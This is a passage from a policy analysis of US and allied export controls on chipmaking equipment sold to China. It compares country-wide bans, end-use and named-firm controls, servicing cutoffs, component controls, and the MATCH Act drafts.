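The simplest way to stop buyers exploiting an overlay limit is to drop it and control every scanner that passes the resolution test. The MATCH Act takes this approach, and an amendment in April 2026 left immersion scanners as the only tools it would ban country-wide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The drawback is that fabs making 28 nm chips couldn't buy new immersion scanners either.

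No physical boundary as clear as the one between air and water separates advanced etchers from ordinary ones, so officials have to combine several parameters. One type of etcher in the 2023 rule counts as advanced only if it has all of these features:

- a power source that can deliver radio-frequency energy in pulses
- a gas valve that switches in less than 300 milliseconds
- a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled heating elements

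The same machine built with 19 heating elements would fall outside that entry. The House committee wants to end this kind of redesign by controlling all tools that can process 300 mm wafers. Advanced fabs use only that size, so a toolmaker couldn't avoid the control without making its machine useless to them. The US entry for node-agnostic ion implanters already specifies equipment for 300 mm wafers, though it adds further technical conditions, according to Base's *ECCN 3B993*.

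A 300 mm rule would cover far more than advanced production. The committee says that fabs making chips at about 90 nm and below widely use 300 mm wafers, and that those at 40 nm and below use only that size. The rule would also stop sales of machines for making ordinary processors, controllers and display chips at those nodes. It would apply to South Korean and Taiwanese plants in China too, unless officials exempted them. McGuire puts 2024 sales to China at over $20 billion for the three American toolmakers, over $11.5 billion for ASML and over $5.5 billion for Tokyo Electron. Most of these sales were probably to 300 mm fabs.

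The committee would allow one exception, for tools that a Chinese company already makes in substantial quantity. American firms could keep selling polishing machines in competition with Hwatsing, while advanced atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools would stay banned. But officials would have to decide, tool by tool, whether a Chinese machine was comparable and how many its maker produced. That would revive some of the technical disputes that a 300 mm rule is supposed to prevent.

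The committee says the wafer-size rule would cover many of the machines in entry 3B993 but would also miss some, so it wants country-wide controls on the whole node-agnostic list as well.

### Relying on the buyer's declared use

The US end-use control depends on what the seller knows about the factory, and it also applies if the seller doesn't know how advanced the factory's chips are. Sellers get most of what they know about a factory from the customer.

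When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on its 2022 rule, several companies complained that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese fab and reach different conclusions, so the less cautious one would win the order. They asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs it was worried about. BIS replied that it also preferred to name firms where possible, but that no list would be complete and sellers would still have to make their own checks.

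A buyer's declared use can also be true at the time of sale and become false later, as with Hua Hong's Fab 6. McGuire says the same may be happening at SMIC's newer plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. SMIC publicly describes them as 28 nm projects, but he says evidence, which he doesn't publish, suggests they are working on processes well below 28 nm.

A declared-use rule does little harm to fabs that really do make chips for cars and washing machines. Officials can also combine it with a technical limit, as BIS did for its less strictly controlled band of scanners. But when a machine can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, the sale depends on what the buyer says it will be used for.

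### The case for covering the whole country

Governments that restrict named firms have to keep finding new ones. McGuire gave Congress a list of Chinese chip companies that were still missing from the Entity List in November 2025. They included several fabs connected to Huawei, some of them across the street from fabs already on the Entity List, and GTX Semiconductor, which he says its backers created to get around the listing of its parent, a research centre called ICRD. A few subsidiaries were on the Entity List but faced milder terms than their parents, among them SMIC's Tianjin company and XMC, a subsidiary of the NAND maker YMTC that also makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

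Delay is a problem even when the facts are public. McGuire listed Huali, Hua Hong's subsidiary, as developing 7 nm chips. Five months passed before BIS told American toolmakers to stop certain shipments to Huali's plant, and a fab can receive a lot of equipment in that time.

The other main argument is that Chinese companies can buy machines for older plants and later move them to advanced ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) attributes this argument to the lawmakers behind the MATCH Act. No public source documents a case of this with a scanner, so the argument rests on companies' opportunity and motive to move the machines. Both are strong where an unlisted fab is next to a listed one with the same owner.

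The best evidence that country-wide controls work better than controls on particular fabs is the shift in Chinese orders between ASML's scanners. Orders stopped for the models that needed a Dutch licence regardless of the buyer, and rose sharply for the 1980i, which then faced only US restrictions on certain fabs. The same customers were buying similar machines from the same company, so the difference in rules is the most likely explanation. The Dutch measure still had limits, because buyers switched to the next most advanced model.

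### The case against

A country-wide ban costs toolmakers more sales than a control on named firms, which lets them keep selling to other Chinese buyers. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a bigger share for Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to the Hindustan Times. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps the companies ahead of their Chinese rivals.

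IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion, roughly everything it sells in China. Its machine sales there are forecast at about $7.3 billion this year, at the exchange rate the House committee used, and servicing adds another $1 billion to $1.5 billion. A ban on only new immersion scanners would cost ASML less, because it could still sell dry scanners and service its installed machines.

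The House committee argues that toolmakers would recover the lost business elsewhere. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that if China were excluded from growth "the fabs would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a temporary hiccup. The head of KLA said something similar. Both men had reason to reassure investors, and their argument works best for chips that the world market needs regardless of where they are made. It is weaker for fabs that exist because Beijing wants a domestic supply, since nobody would build those elsewhere. Some of the Chinese buying in 2023 and 2024 was stockpiling, which would have ended anyway.

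A country-wide ban would also restrict the supply of chips for cars and appliances. McGuire and the committee count slower growth in China's ordinary chip production as a benefit, because they fear that other countries will come to depend on it. Anyone who doesn't share that aim should count the slowdown as a drawback, which makes the 300 mm proposal look much worse.

Governments would also lose bargaining room if Congress wrote a ban into law. Officials who license sales fab by fab can tighten or relax the controls gradually, and can trade concessions as they did with the Affiliates Rule.

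China may respond more strongly to a broad ban. IO+ reports that Beijing adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A country-wide ban would expose companies to those penalties on many more contracts than listing one fab would.

### Checking on machines after delivery

Controls on named firms or declared uses work only if someone can find out where a machine is and what it makes. In 2023 a commenter warned the US Bureau of Industry and Security that a Chinese fab could resell a whole production line to a company making military products. The bureau answered that moving a machine to a forbidden user already requires a licence, that toolmakers usually have staff on site, and that some licences require an import certificate from the Chinese authorities.

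These safeguards are weakest against a fab that intends to break the rules, because it won't apply for a licence to move the machine. Staff on site might notice a newly arrived machine, but McGuire says that American companies stopped all support at advanced Chinese fabs when Washington restricted servicing. Dutch and Japanese engineers still work there, and their governments have no general ban on supplying the buyers. An import certificate shows only what the Chinese authorities are willing to confirm.

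The House committee proposes five measures for tools that remain legal to sell:

1. Apply a listed fab's restrictions automatically to all its subsidiaries and affiliates, with a lower threshold than the Affiliates Rule's 50% ownership.
2. Make toolmakers sell only to the final user and inspect the fabs regularly.
3. Make toolmakers notify BIS of exports, as they already must under one existing licence exemption.
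4. Require location-tracking technology in suitable machines.
5. Take more cases against companies that should have known an intermediary would divert their products.

The ban on selling through intermediaries would be the easiest to apply, because the toolmaker controls who signs the contract. Inspections would need the fab's consent, and the inspectors would work for a company that wants to sell the fab more tools. Location tracking would have to be precise enough to distinguish buildings on opposite sides of a street, and it would still have missed the change at Hua Hong's Fab 6, because no machine had to move.

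### The options compared

The table scores each option on how easily advanced fabs could still get useful machines (leakage), how much it would harm other buyers and toolmakers (collateral cost), and how well officials could enforce it. The scores are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Option | Leakage | Collateral cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners below an overlay limit, country-wide | High, through upgrades and near-miss models | Low | Medium, since officials rely on the maker's figures |
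| All immersion scanners, country-wide | Low for scanners | Medium | High |
| Node-agnostic list, country-wide | Medium, through redesign | High | Medium |
| All 300 mm tools, country-wide | Lowest | Highest | High, apart from the exception for tools China makes |
| Any tool, by declared use | High | Lowest | Low |
| Any tool, for named firms | High, through new firms and transfers | Low | Medium |
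| Any tool, for named firms and all affiliates | Medium | Medium | Low, since officials must trace ownership |

A country-wide control on all immersion scanners is harder to get around than an overlay limit and easier to enforce, but governments may not accept its effect on 28 nm fabs. Refusing only the immersion scanners bound for logic and memory fabs near the advanced threshold would reduce that effect, but would again mean relying on buyers to declare the use truthfully.

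For other tools the choice is harder. The 300 mm rule lets through the fewest tools that could make advanced chips, but it also affects more ordinary trade than the alternatives, so it suits a government that also wants to slow China's production of older chips. A government concerned only with advanced chips would do better to start with the tools that Chinese firms can't replace and to restrict the others according to which firm is buying.

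Smuggling would remain a problem under every option. A country-wide ban makes it easier to recognise, because any controlled machine that arrives in China without a licence is evidence of a violation. If the controls apply only to named firms, investigators also have to prove who ended up with the machine.

### Three proposals

The House committee published its proposals in October 2025, McGuire in November 2025 and AEI in April 2026. All three want a broader country-wide ban and differ mainly in which tools it would cover.

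| | House committee | McGuire | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide controls | All 300 mm tools, plus the node-agnostic list | The same | Scanners that meet technical limits, with key components to follow |
| Licence policy | Presumption of denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Named firms | Add CXMT and all logic chipmakers at 45 nm and below | Add all parents and subsidiaries of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Huawei, and all Chinese toolmakers | No new listings |
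| Ordinary Chinese chips | Slow their growth | Slow their growth | Not a target |

McGuire endorses all the committee's recommendations, so their positions differ only in detail. The committee's plan for named firms would move the threshold for listing logic chipmakers from 16/14 nm to 45 nm. That would add every 28 nm logic fab in China, making the named-firm control almost country-wide for logic chips.

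AEI's proposal is narrower and would cost less, but it would not affect most of the trade in etching, deposition and inspection tools. That is a serious gap if those tools limit SMIC's output more than scanners do. They might, since only a small share of the scanner fleet is making advanced chips.

The proposals also differ in the work they would create for BIS. AEI argues that technical limits would spare BIS staff from judging each application and proving what a seller knew. The limits would remove the need to prove knowledge, because a machine either meets them or doesn't. But it is doubtful that they would spare staff the work of reviewing applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials still have to read any that companies send, though companies that expect a refusal may send fewer. BIS would also need engineers to revise the limits whenever a new upgrade came out.

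The committee wants Congress to give BIS more money, better computer systems, more lawyers and investigators, and more freedom to hire experts. It also wants more staff for the State Department and the intelligence agencies. McGuire asks for much the same, along with wider access to classified computer systems so that officials can use intelligence about Chinese fabs. He considers country-wide controls relatively easy to run, which implies that much of the extra capacity would go to his plan's controls on named firms.

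One toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates, which suggests how heavy the licensing workload can be. With a country-wide policy of denial, BIS could answer most such requests quickly. It would then need its investigators to trace machines that companies route through other countries, as Applied Materials did through South Korea.

The committee also wants Congress to pay insiders, including people in China, who report serious violations. If a fab has moved a machine across the street, or left it in place and started using it to make 7 nm chips, an employee may be one of the few people who can tell US officials.

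## Cutting off servicing, spare parts and components

A ban on new machines would leave Chinese fabs with the ones they already own. In a study for the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's 2020 paper, estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and March 2026. About 270 of these are NXT:1980i machines, 28 are more precise models and about 45 are older, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's report on the study, *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026).

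Scanners wear out, and ASML supplies most of the parts and expertise needed to maintain them. Brown and Khan, McGuire and AEI all want the United States and its allies to cut off that support for the scanners that make advanced chips.

### What wears out

The light in a DUV scanner comes from a laser that sends an electric discharge through a high-pressure mixture of gases, including argon and fluorine. The discharge erodes the electrodes and the fluorine corrodes the chamber, so engineers must refresh the gas and eventually replace the chamber. An immersion scanner's laser fires about 6,000 times a second. If each wafer has about 100 exposure fields, and each field needs a twentieth of a second of light, a scanner that exposes 1.45 million wafers a year fires more than 40 billion pulses. Chambers last tens of billions of pulses, so a busy machine needs a new chamber every year or so.

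The main lens lasts a long time, but smaller optical parts near the laser, where the light is most intense, degrade sooner. The water under the lens leaves residue on whatever it touches. The tables that hold the wafers also wear, and the pattern prints out of focus if a wafer doesn't lie flat.

A scanner's alignment drifts. Software can correct some kinds of error, but an engineer has to realign or replace the part that causes the rest. AEI says these scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does it on site in China.

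Without maintenance, a scanner would probably become too imprecise for 7 nm chips well before it stopped working. Its owner could still use it for 28 nm production, or for the coarser layers of an advanced chip.

### Who may do the work

US restrictions on American citizens and companies, imposed in October 2022, led US toolmakers to stop all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, including remote support, according to McGuire. Lam Research pulled American engineers out of its Chinese operations and asked its US employees to stop serving customers there, S&P Global reported at the time. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam stopped supplying the NAND maker YMTC and could no longer support its existing machines without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. YMTC also let some core employees resign because they were US citizens, according to TrendForce's *If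 U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up may* (2022).

These restrictions don't apply to a Dutch engineer working for ASML. In late March 2024 the US government said it would start asking allies to stop their companies from servicing Chinese customers' tools, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch govt to stop ASML from maintaining lithography gear*. That August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China and supply parts for them (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*).

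The Dutch foreign ministry soon indicated that it was not planning additional servicing restrictions. It said ASML already needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had sold earlier, and that from 6 September 2024 this also applied to the 1970i and 1980i (AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024)). The requirement therefore covers most of the Chinese fleet.

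Dutch officials seem to grant many servicing licences. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs. ASML may do basic maintenance but not upgrades that improve a machine's performance by more than a narrow margin, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The Dutch government could therefore end most servicing by refusing the licences, without a new law.

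Japan has less to refuse, because its controls on technology don't cover repairs. Tokyo Electron can still service advanced deposition and etching tools in fabs known to make advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

### What happened when the Americans left

McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML, and that a servicing ban would gradually reduce its advanced production. If servicing continues, he expects China to be able to keep its 7 nm capacity for the foreseeable future, and AEI warns that the fleet could run indefinitely. Neither estimates how fast the machines would fail without servicing.

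The American withdrawal in 2022 is the closest thing to a test of cutting off servicing. Investors expected it to hurt SMIC, whose shares fell 9.3% in three days, according to Bloomberg's *US chip suppliers pull back from China's Yangtze Memory after Biden ban* (2022). But less than a year later SMIC was making 7 nm processors for Huawei's phones in Shanghai, and it has since introduced a denser process.

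Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, attributes this largely to loose American licensing. SMIC ordered machines for its older fabs that only the Shanghai plant could plausibly use. It also got spare parts for that plant through outside vendors, some of them probably its own subsidiaries. One had premises beside SMIC's Beijing fab. McGuire puts more weight on the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, whose machines and maintenance helped SMIC's most advanced fab expand and improve its yields after it lost American support.

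If McGuire is right, a ban that the Dutch and Japanese governments joined would do much more damage than the American one. If the American ban was weakened by spare parts bought through intermediaries, a wider ban would solve only part of the problem, because an unlisted Chinese trading company could keep ordering them. Fuller predicted that strict licensing and the lack of servicing would eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm. That prediction has not been tested, because SMIC has never lost both its allied engineers and its supply of parts.

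SMIC also had experience with its machines, whereas Fujian Jinhua, the memory maker that halted operations in 2019, was still bringing its tools online when its suppliers' engineers left. A servicing ban would probably do the most harm to plants at that stage, such as Huawei's newest fabs, where engineers still have to install the scanners and match them to one another.

### How long a shrinking fleet would last

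China's surplus of scanners would reduce the effect. The table shows how long a fleet of 340 could sustain three levels of advanced output, based on the earlier estimate that 60,000 wafers a month need about 25 scanners. It assumes that the fleet loses a fixed share of its working machines each year, that no new ones arrive and that advanced logic has priority for those that remain.

| Machines lost each year | 600,000 wafers a month (most ambitious 2030 target) | 100,000 wafers a month | 60,000 wafers a month |
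|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| 20% | 17 months | 9 years | 12 years |
| 40% | 7 months | 4 years | 5 years |

The loss rates are only illustrative, but at any of them a ban would make Beijing's most ambitious target unattainable long before it reduced current output.

The table probably makes China's position look better than it would be. A fab can't easily borrow a scanner from another city, because moving one means dismantling, reinstalling and recalibrating it, and ASML's engineers normally do that work. Machines would also lose the accuracy needed for 7 nm before they failed completely. The losses might not be spread evenly over the years. If Chinese firms couldn't make or refurbish laser chambers, for example, most of the fleet would run out of them at about the same time. Stripping some scanners to repair others would postpone that, as would any stock of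 spare parts the fabs have built up.

A cutoff would mainly reduce production of chips other than advanced logic, because keeping 25 or 40 scanners running for advanced logic would mean taking parts, and sometimes whole machines, from fabs that supply carmakers and phone companies.

### The objection that a ban would give the scanners away

@lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, argued in November 2026 that ending ASML's servicing would "unlock" lithography for China. The argument, which the Hindustan Times also summarised, runs as follows:

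1. Once ASML has to abandon its parts and service contracts, a fleet of about 350 scanners, worth over $25 billion, passes to the state-backed toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna.
2. Aishengna hires ASML's local staff and takes the machines apart.
3. It also gains access to the data the machines generate, which even the fabs that own them can't see. ASML uses this data to develop its next models.
4. Aishengna learns to build scanners as good as the banned ones, and export controls on scanners become irrelevant.

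He also thinks Washington gains by letting ASML sell some immersion scanners to China, because no Chinese start-up can break into a market that ASML supplies. He cites Nikon's failure to get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs.

The staff are a weakness of the ban because technicians who have maintained these scanners for ASML could do much of the same work for a Chinese employer, and neither Washington nor The Hague could easily stop Chinese citizens from changing jobs. They would help keep existing scanners running immediately, whereas any help with designing a new scanner would take years to produce results. But ASML also loses staff without a ban, and former employees are behind the Chinese EUV prototype. CSIS describes a similar pattern in electric cars, where most of Tesla's early Chinese employees now reportedly work for competing Chinese firms, even though Tesla still has a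 factory in Shanghai.

Chinese engineers reportedly built the EUV prototype by reverse-engineering older ASML tools, while ASML was still in China. PurePC's *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej* repeats a National Interest story that Chinese engineers broke a DUV scanner while dismantling it and had to call ASML to repair it. The story is unconfirmed, and ASML hasn't commented. If true, it suggests that having ASML on call made the attempt less risky. However, a fab that depends on ASML has a reason not to take a working scanner apart, and a ban would remove that reason.

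The claim about machine data is harder to judge. Fuller reports that, in inspection tools, KLA has similarly used data from the advanced fabs that run its machines to pull far ahead of potential competitors. For scanners, the claim rests on @lithos_graphein's own experience. Aishengna would have to extract the data from ASML's software and interpret it without ASML's design models. Much of the data would describe the behaviour of ASML's lenses and stages, so it would be most useful to a firm making a close copy.

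Even full access to a machine doesn't provide everything needed to make one. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue that access can speed up learning about components and reveal some design choices, but can't provide the experience of making thousands of processes work together, established relations with suppliers or the skills to maintain the machine. Their paper is about EUV, and the obstacles are probably lower for DUV scanners, because these are older and simpler and Aishengna has already built one.

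The argument about keeping competitors out is the least convincing. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner since September 2025, according to Capacity's *China's DUV machines threaten ASML's chip monopoly*, while ASML was still selling China dozens of 1980i machines. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) reports that Aishengna's first customers should include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Beijing's quota for domestic equipment also means that a better foreign machine can't shut out a Chinese one as it might in an open market. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee, went further, telling a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry whatever happened and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+.

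A servicing ban would therefore speed up some copying that is already under way. Whether the ban would still be worthwhile depends on how quickly the scanners would fail compared with how quickly Chinese engineers could learn to repair them, and there is little evidence on either.

### Banning service by machine or by fab

A government can reduce the risk by limiting the ban. AEI proposes cutting off servicing for any machine in China above a technical threshold, so that unlisted fabs couldn't keep one running. If the threshold included the 1980i, ASML would have to stop servicing about 298 of the 343 scanners, or 87% of the fleet, which is close to the outcome @lithos_graphein fears.

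Brown and Khan would restrict parts and maintenance only for machines installed at advanced fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. ASML would keep its staff, contracts and data at the other fabs, and its engineers could still notice when a machine disappeared. The MATCH Act, as introduced, takes a middle course by naming five companies and covering all their fabs and affiliates.

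A ban that covers only some fabs is easier to evade. A 28 nm fab with a service contract could order more parts than it needs and send the rest to an advanced one, much as SMIC's vendors did. Brown and Khan warn that Chinese firms could also move key components or half-finished wafers between fabs. A restricted fab could then have its most demanding layers printed on a scanner that ASML still calibrates. Investigators would find these transfers harder to spot than a missing machine.

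### The General Prohibition 10 route

McGuire proposes a way for Washington to restrict allied engineers under existing rules if their governments won't act. The tenth general prohibition in the US export regulations forbids anyone to sell, move, use or service an item under US jurisdiction if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on this prohibition to warn companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

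McGuire wants BIS to issue guidance stating that each Chinese fab marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List has probably acquired equipment or components in violation of the controls, or is likely to make chips in violation of them. Companies of any nationality would then need a US licence to service the machines in those fabs. Countries with equivalent restrictions could be exempt.

BIS could impose a cutoff quickly, without waiting for Congress, but the legal basis is weaker for scanners than for American machines because the prohibition applies only to items under US jurisdiction. ASML said in 2024 that, under US regulations, the new Dutch licensing requirement meant it would seek licences to ship the 1970i and 1980i from the Dutch government instead of the US government. Washington would be reclaiming authority over machines whose export it had left to the Dutch.

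The machine must also be connected with a violation. Most scanners reached China lawfully, so for those BIS would have to rely on the claim that the fab is using them to make chips illegally. A presumption covering every machine in a building is simple to apply, but a toolmaker with clean records for a particular scanner would have grounds to challenge it.

The guidance would also not cover fabs without the mark, such as Hua Hong's two plants when BIS sent its letters in April 2026.

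ASML would find it hard to ignore such guidance, since it sells to American chipmakers and owns Cymer, the California company that makes light sources for its scanners. If diplomacy failed, AEI would use that dependence by having the president extend the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to American components and software used in servicing. Washington can already withhold parts that Cymer makes in California from listed fabs, because they are under US jurisdiction wherever ASML ships them from. But a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, also makes lasers for immersion scanners, and Washington would need Tokyo's help to stop Chinese fabs from turning to it.

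### Components for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese fabs need spare parts to keep foreign machines running, and Chinese toolmakers buy foreign components to build their own machines. The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to them. McGuire says the allies have no comparable restriction on these buyers. They control only components specially designed for tools they already restrict for all buyers in China.

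The table shows what that means for some common components. The suppliers are examples, not a complete list.

| Component | Examples of suppliers | Licence needed to sell to a listed Chinese toolmaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers for DUV scanners | Cymer (United States), Gigaphoton (Japan) | Yes for Cymer. For Gigaphoton, only if specially designed for a restricted scanner |
| Scanner lenses | Zeiss (Germany) | Only if specially designed for a restricted scanner |
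| Radio-frequency power supplies | MKS, Advanced Energy (United States) | Yes |
| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Not usually |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (United Kingdom), Ebara (Japan) | Not usually |
| Gas flow controllers | Horiba, Fujikin (Japan) | Not usually |

The United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of these subsystems, according to McGuire, and toolmakers often design machines to accept competing vendors' versions. A Chinese etcher maker that loses its American power supplies can therefore look for Japanese ones.

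McGuire proposes applying the footnote 5 rule to every Chinese toolmaker and suspending the exemption for the 33 allied countries until they match the American controls. Japanese pumps and Swiss valves would then need US licences if they contained a chip made with American technology. The rule might not cover a simple valve with no electronics, but valves and pumps for chipmaking tools usually have electronic controllers.

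AEI argues that governments should control complete tools before components. It accepts that Chinese firms could buy restricted parts through other countries and assemble a scanner themselves, but gives this lower priority because it is much harder than buying a complete machine. This reasoning suits scanners but is less persuasive for etching and deposition tools, which Chinese companies already assemble in large numbers.

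Lenses and scanner lasers are the easiest components to control, because few companies make them and they have few other uses. Pumps and valves are also used in factories that make solar panels, displays and medicines. A ban on all sales of these parts to China would affect those factories too, so governments would do better to restrict only the sales that go to named toolmakers and watch for intermediaries.

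Spare parts offer a way round such a rule. SemiWiki's *China’s hoard of chip-making tools* quotes an industry figure as saying that Chinese copies of Lam's etchers had become so close to the originals that the same spare parts fitted both. A 28 nm fab that lawfully buys spares for its Lam machines could pass them to a Chinese toolmaker to build into new etchers.

Controls on components may also hinder Aishengna less than other toolmakers, because most of the parts in its scanner reportedly come from Chinese suppliers. Cutting off the imported parts could stop production if they include the lens or the laser, but Aishengna could probably find substitutes for pumps and valves.

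## Getting allied governments to match the controls

American law alone can't close the largest remaining gaps. ASML still sells immersion scanners to China under Dutch licences, Tokyo Electron sells ordinary etchers from Japan, and engineers from both companies work in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The United States can persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to match its controls, offer them something in return, or claim jurisdiction over the machines. Under the MATCH Act, officials would try persuasion for several months, then claim jurisdiction if that failed.

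As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not yet law. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Leaders of both chambers then agreed to include the act in the combined bill, which people familiar with the talks told Eastland could come out within days. Both chambers still have to pass the combined bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one also faces a fight over its provisions on military cooperation with Israel, which twelve senators want to remove (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).

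### Negotiation

Japan and the Netherlands have followed American export rules before, but it took them months. Japan's first rules came into force nine months after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch ones after eleven. After the American rule of December 2024, the Netherlands took four months to follow and Japan about six. Both times, they adopted much of the American list of machines but left out the restrictions on particular fabs.

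A new round would mostly cover what they left out, including the servicing ban that the Dutch government declined to impose in 2024.

American negotiators can also point to less recent action at home. In the earlier rounds, US companies gave up the business first and the allies followed. ChinaTalk notes that Washington has not substantively updated its equipment controls since December 2024, and that the Trump administration has considered loosening its chip controls. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask whether the American rules will still exist in two years. Writing the rules into law would partly address that concern.

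Dutch foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma took his objections to Washington in June, where he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). The only US concession made public since then concerns servicing.

### Payment and trade concessions

The US House of Representatives' April bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would require officials to brief Congress within 90 days on incentives that might encourage allies to adopt the controls. A later draft also calls for an assessment of what additional incentives allies would need. The drafts contain no money for allies.

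Full compensation would be expensive. Replacing even a fifth of what ASML earns in China would cost over $1.6 billion a year, and Tokyo Electron would have a claim too. It would also be hard to justify because, on the forecasts above, ASML's machine sales outside China will grow by about €9 billion in 2026, more than its total expected machine sales in China.

Washington could offer lower tariffs instead. In late November it announced plans for new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and Japan, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). The EU wants Washington to respect the 15% tariff ceiling they agreed in 2025, and says about €22 billion of its exports still face higher rates.

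Such a trade would be awkward to arrange with Europe because the European Commission negotiates tariffs for all 27 member states, while the Dutch government decides on licences for ASML. ASML and its suppliers would also bear most of the lost sales, while exporters across the EU would share the benefit. A bargain would be simpler with Japan, whose government handles both tariffs and export licences. Both Europe and Japan may see relief from a tariff that Washington has only just threatened as pressure rather than compensation.

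### How US law could reach a Dutch scanner

The third route is the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). If ASML shipped an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands to a Chinese 28 nm fab that is on no US list, the chips in the scanner would bring it under US jurisdiction, but BIS exempts exports from the Netherlands.

To stop this sale, BIS would have to end the exemption and also remove the overlay limit from the American country-wide list. The 1980i's overlay is 0.1 nm above that limit, and the buyer has no footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. The table shows when ASML would need an American licence in addition to any Dutch one.

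| Sale from the Netherlands | Today | Exemption ended | Exemption ended and overlay limit dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i to any Chinese-owned fab | No | Yes | Yes |
| NXT:1980i to a fab with the footnote 5 mark | No | Yes | Yes |
| NXT:1980i to an unlisted 28 nm fab | No | No | Yes |
| Dry scanner to an unlisted 28 nm fab | No | No | No |

BIS could also forbid the use of American parts, such as Cymer's light sources, in any scanner bound for China. Such a ban would have a firmer legal basis than the argument about chips, because it concerns goods exported from the United States. It would work less well against Nikon or Tokyo Electron if they can find Japanese replacements for their American parts.

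Enforcement would be difficult. BIS can't inspect a Dutch factory without Dutch consent, so it would largely depend on ASML's own compliance. ASML would probably obey, but Washington would struggle to carry out its ultimate threat of cutting the company off from American parts. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, and cutting it off would disrupt the fabs that make AI chips for American companies.

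Servicing raises a harder legal question because US export law mostly applies to goods, and a Dutch engineer who recalibrates a scanner may not be exporting any. The drafts of the act address this by covering any item that "is or can be made subject to" US export rules, including a foreign machine with any amount of controlled American content. Repairing a scanner that ASML lawfully sold years ago would then require an American licence if the scanner is in a fab the act covers. An ally could accept Washington's right to control new sales but still reject its right to control those older machines.

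### The drafts of the MATCH Act

Members of both chambers of Congress introduced versions of the bill in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. In June Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the House bill, proposed a revised text as an amendment to the defence bill (Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gives details of the Senate bill.

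| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | Baumgartner's text, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools to restrict country-wide | All those that already need a US licence for China, all immersion scanners, some etching and deposition tools, and by default the main node-agnostic entry | Include immersion scanners | The main US entries for advanced tools, and immersion scanners |
| Fabs to cut off | Advanced fabs, and plants linked to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker | Designated Chinese facilities | Advanced fabs, Chinese toolmakers' plants, and plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if US rules already restrict the company |
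| Servicing at those fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear policy |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Extension | Once, by up to 90 days | By up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| If an ally declines | Officials must extend US controls to its tools | The same, if diplomacy has failed and delay would materially harm national security | Officials must extend US controls to its tools, directly or indirectly |

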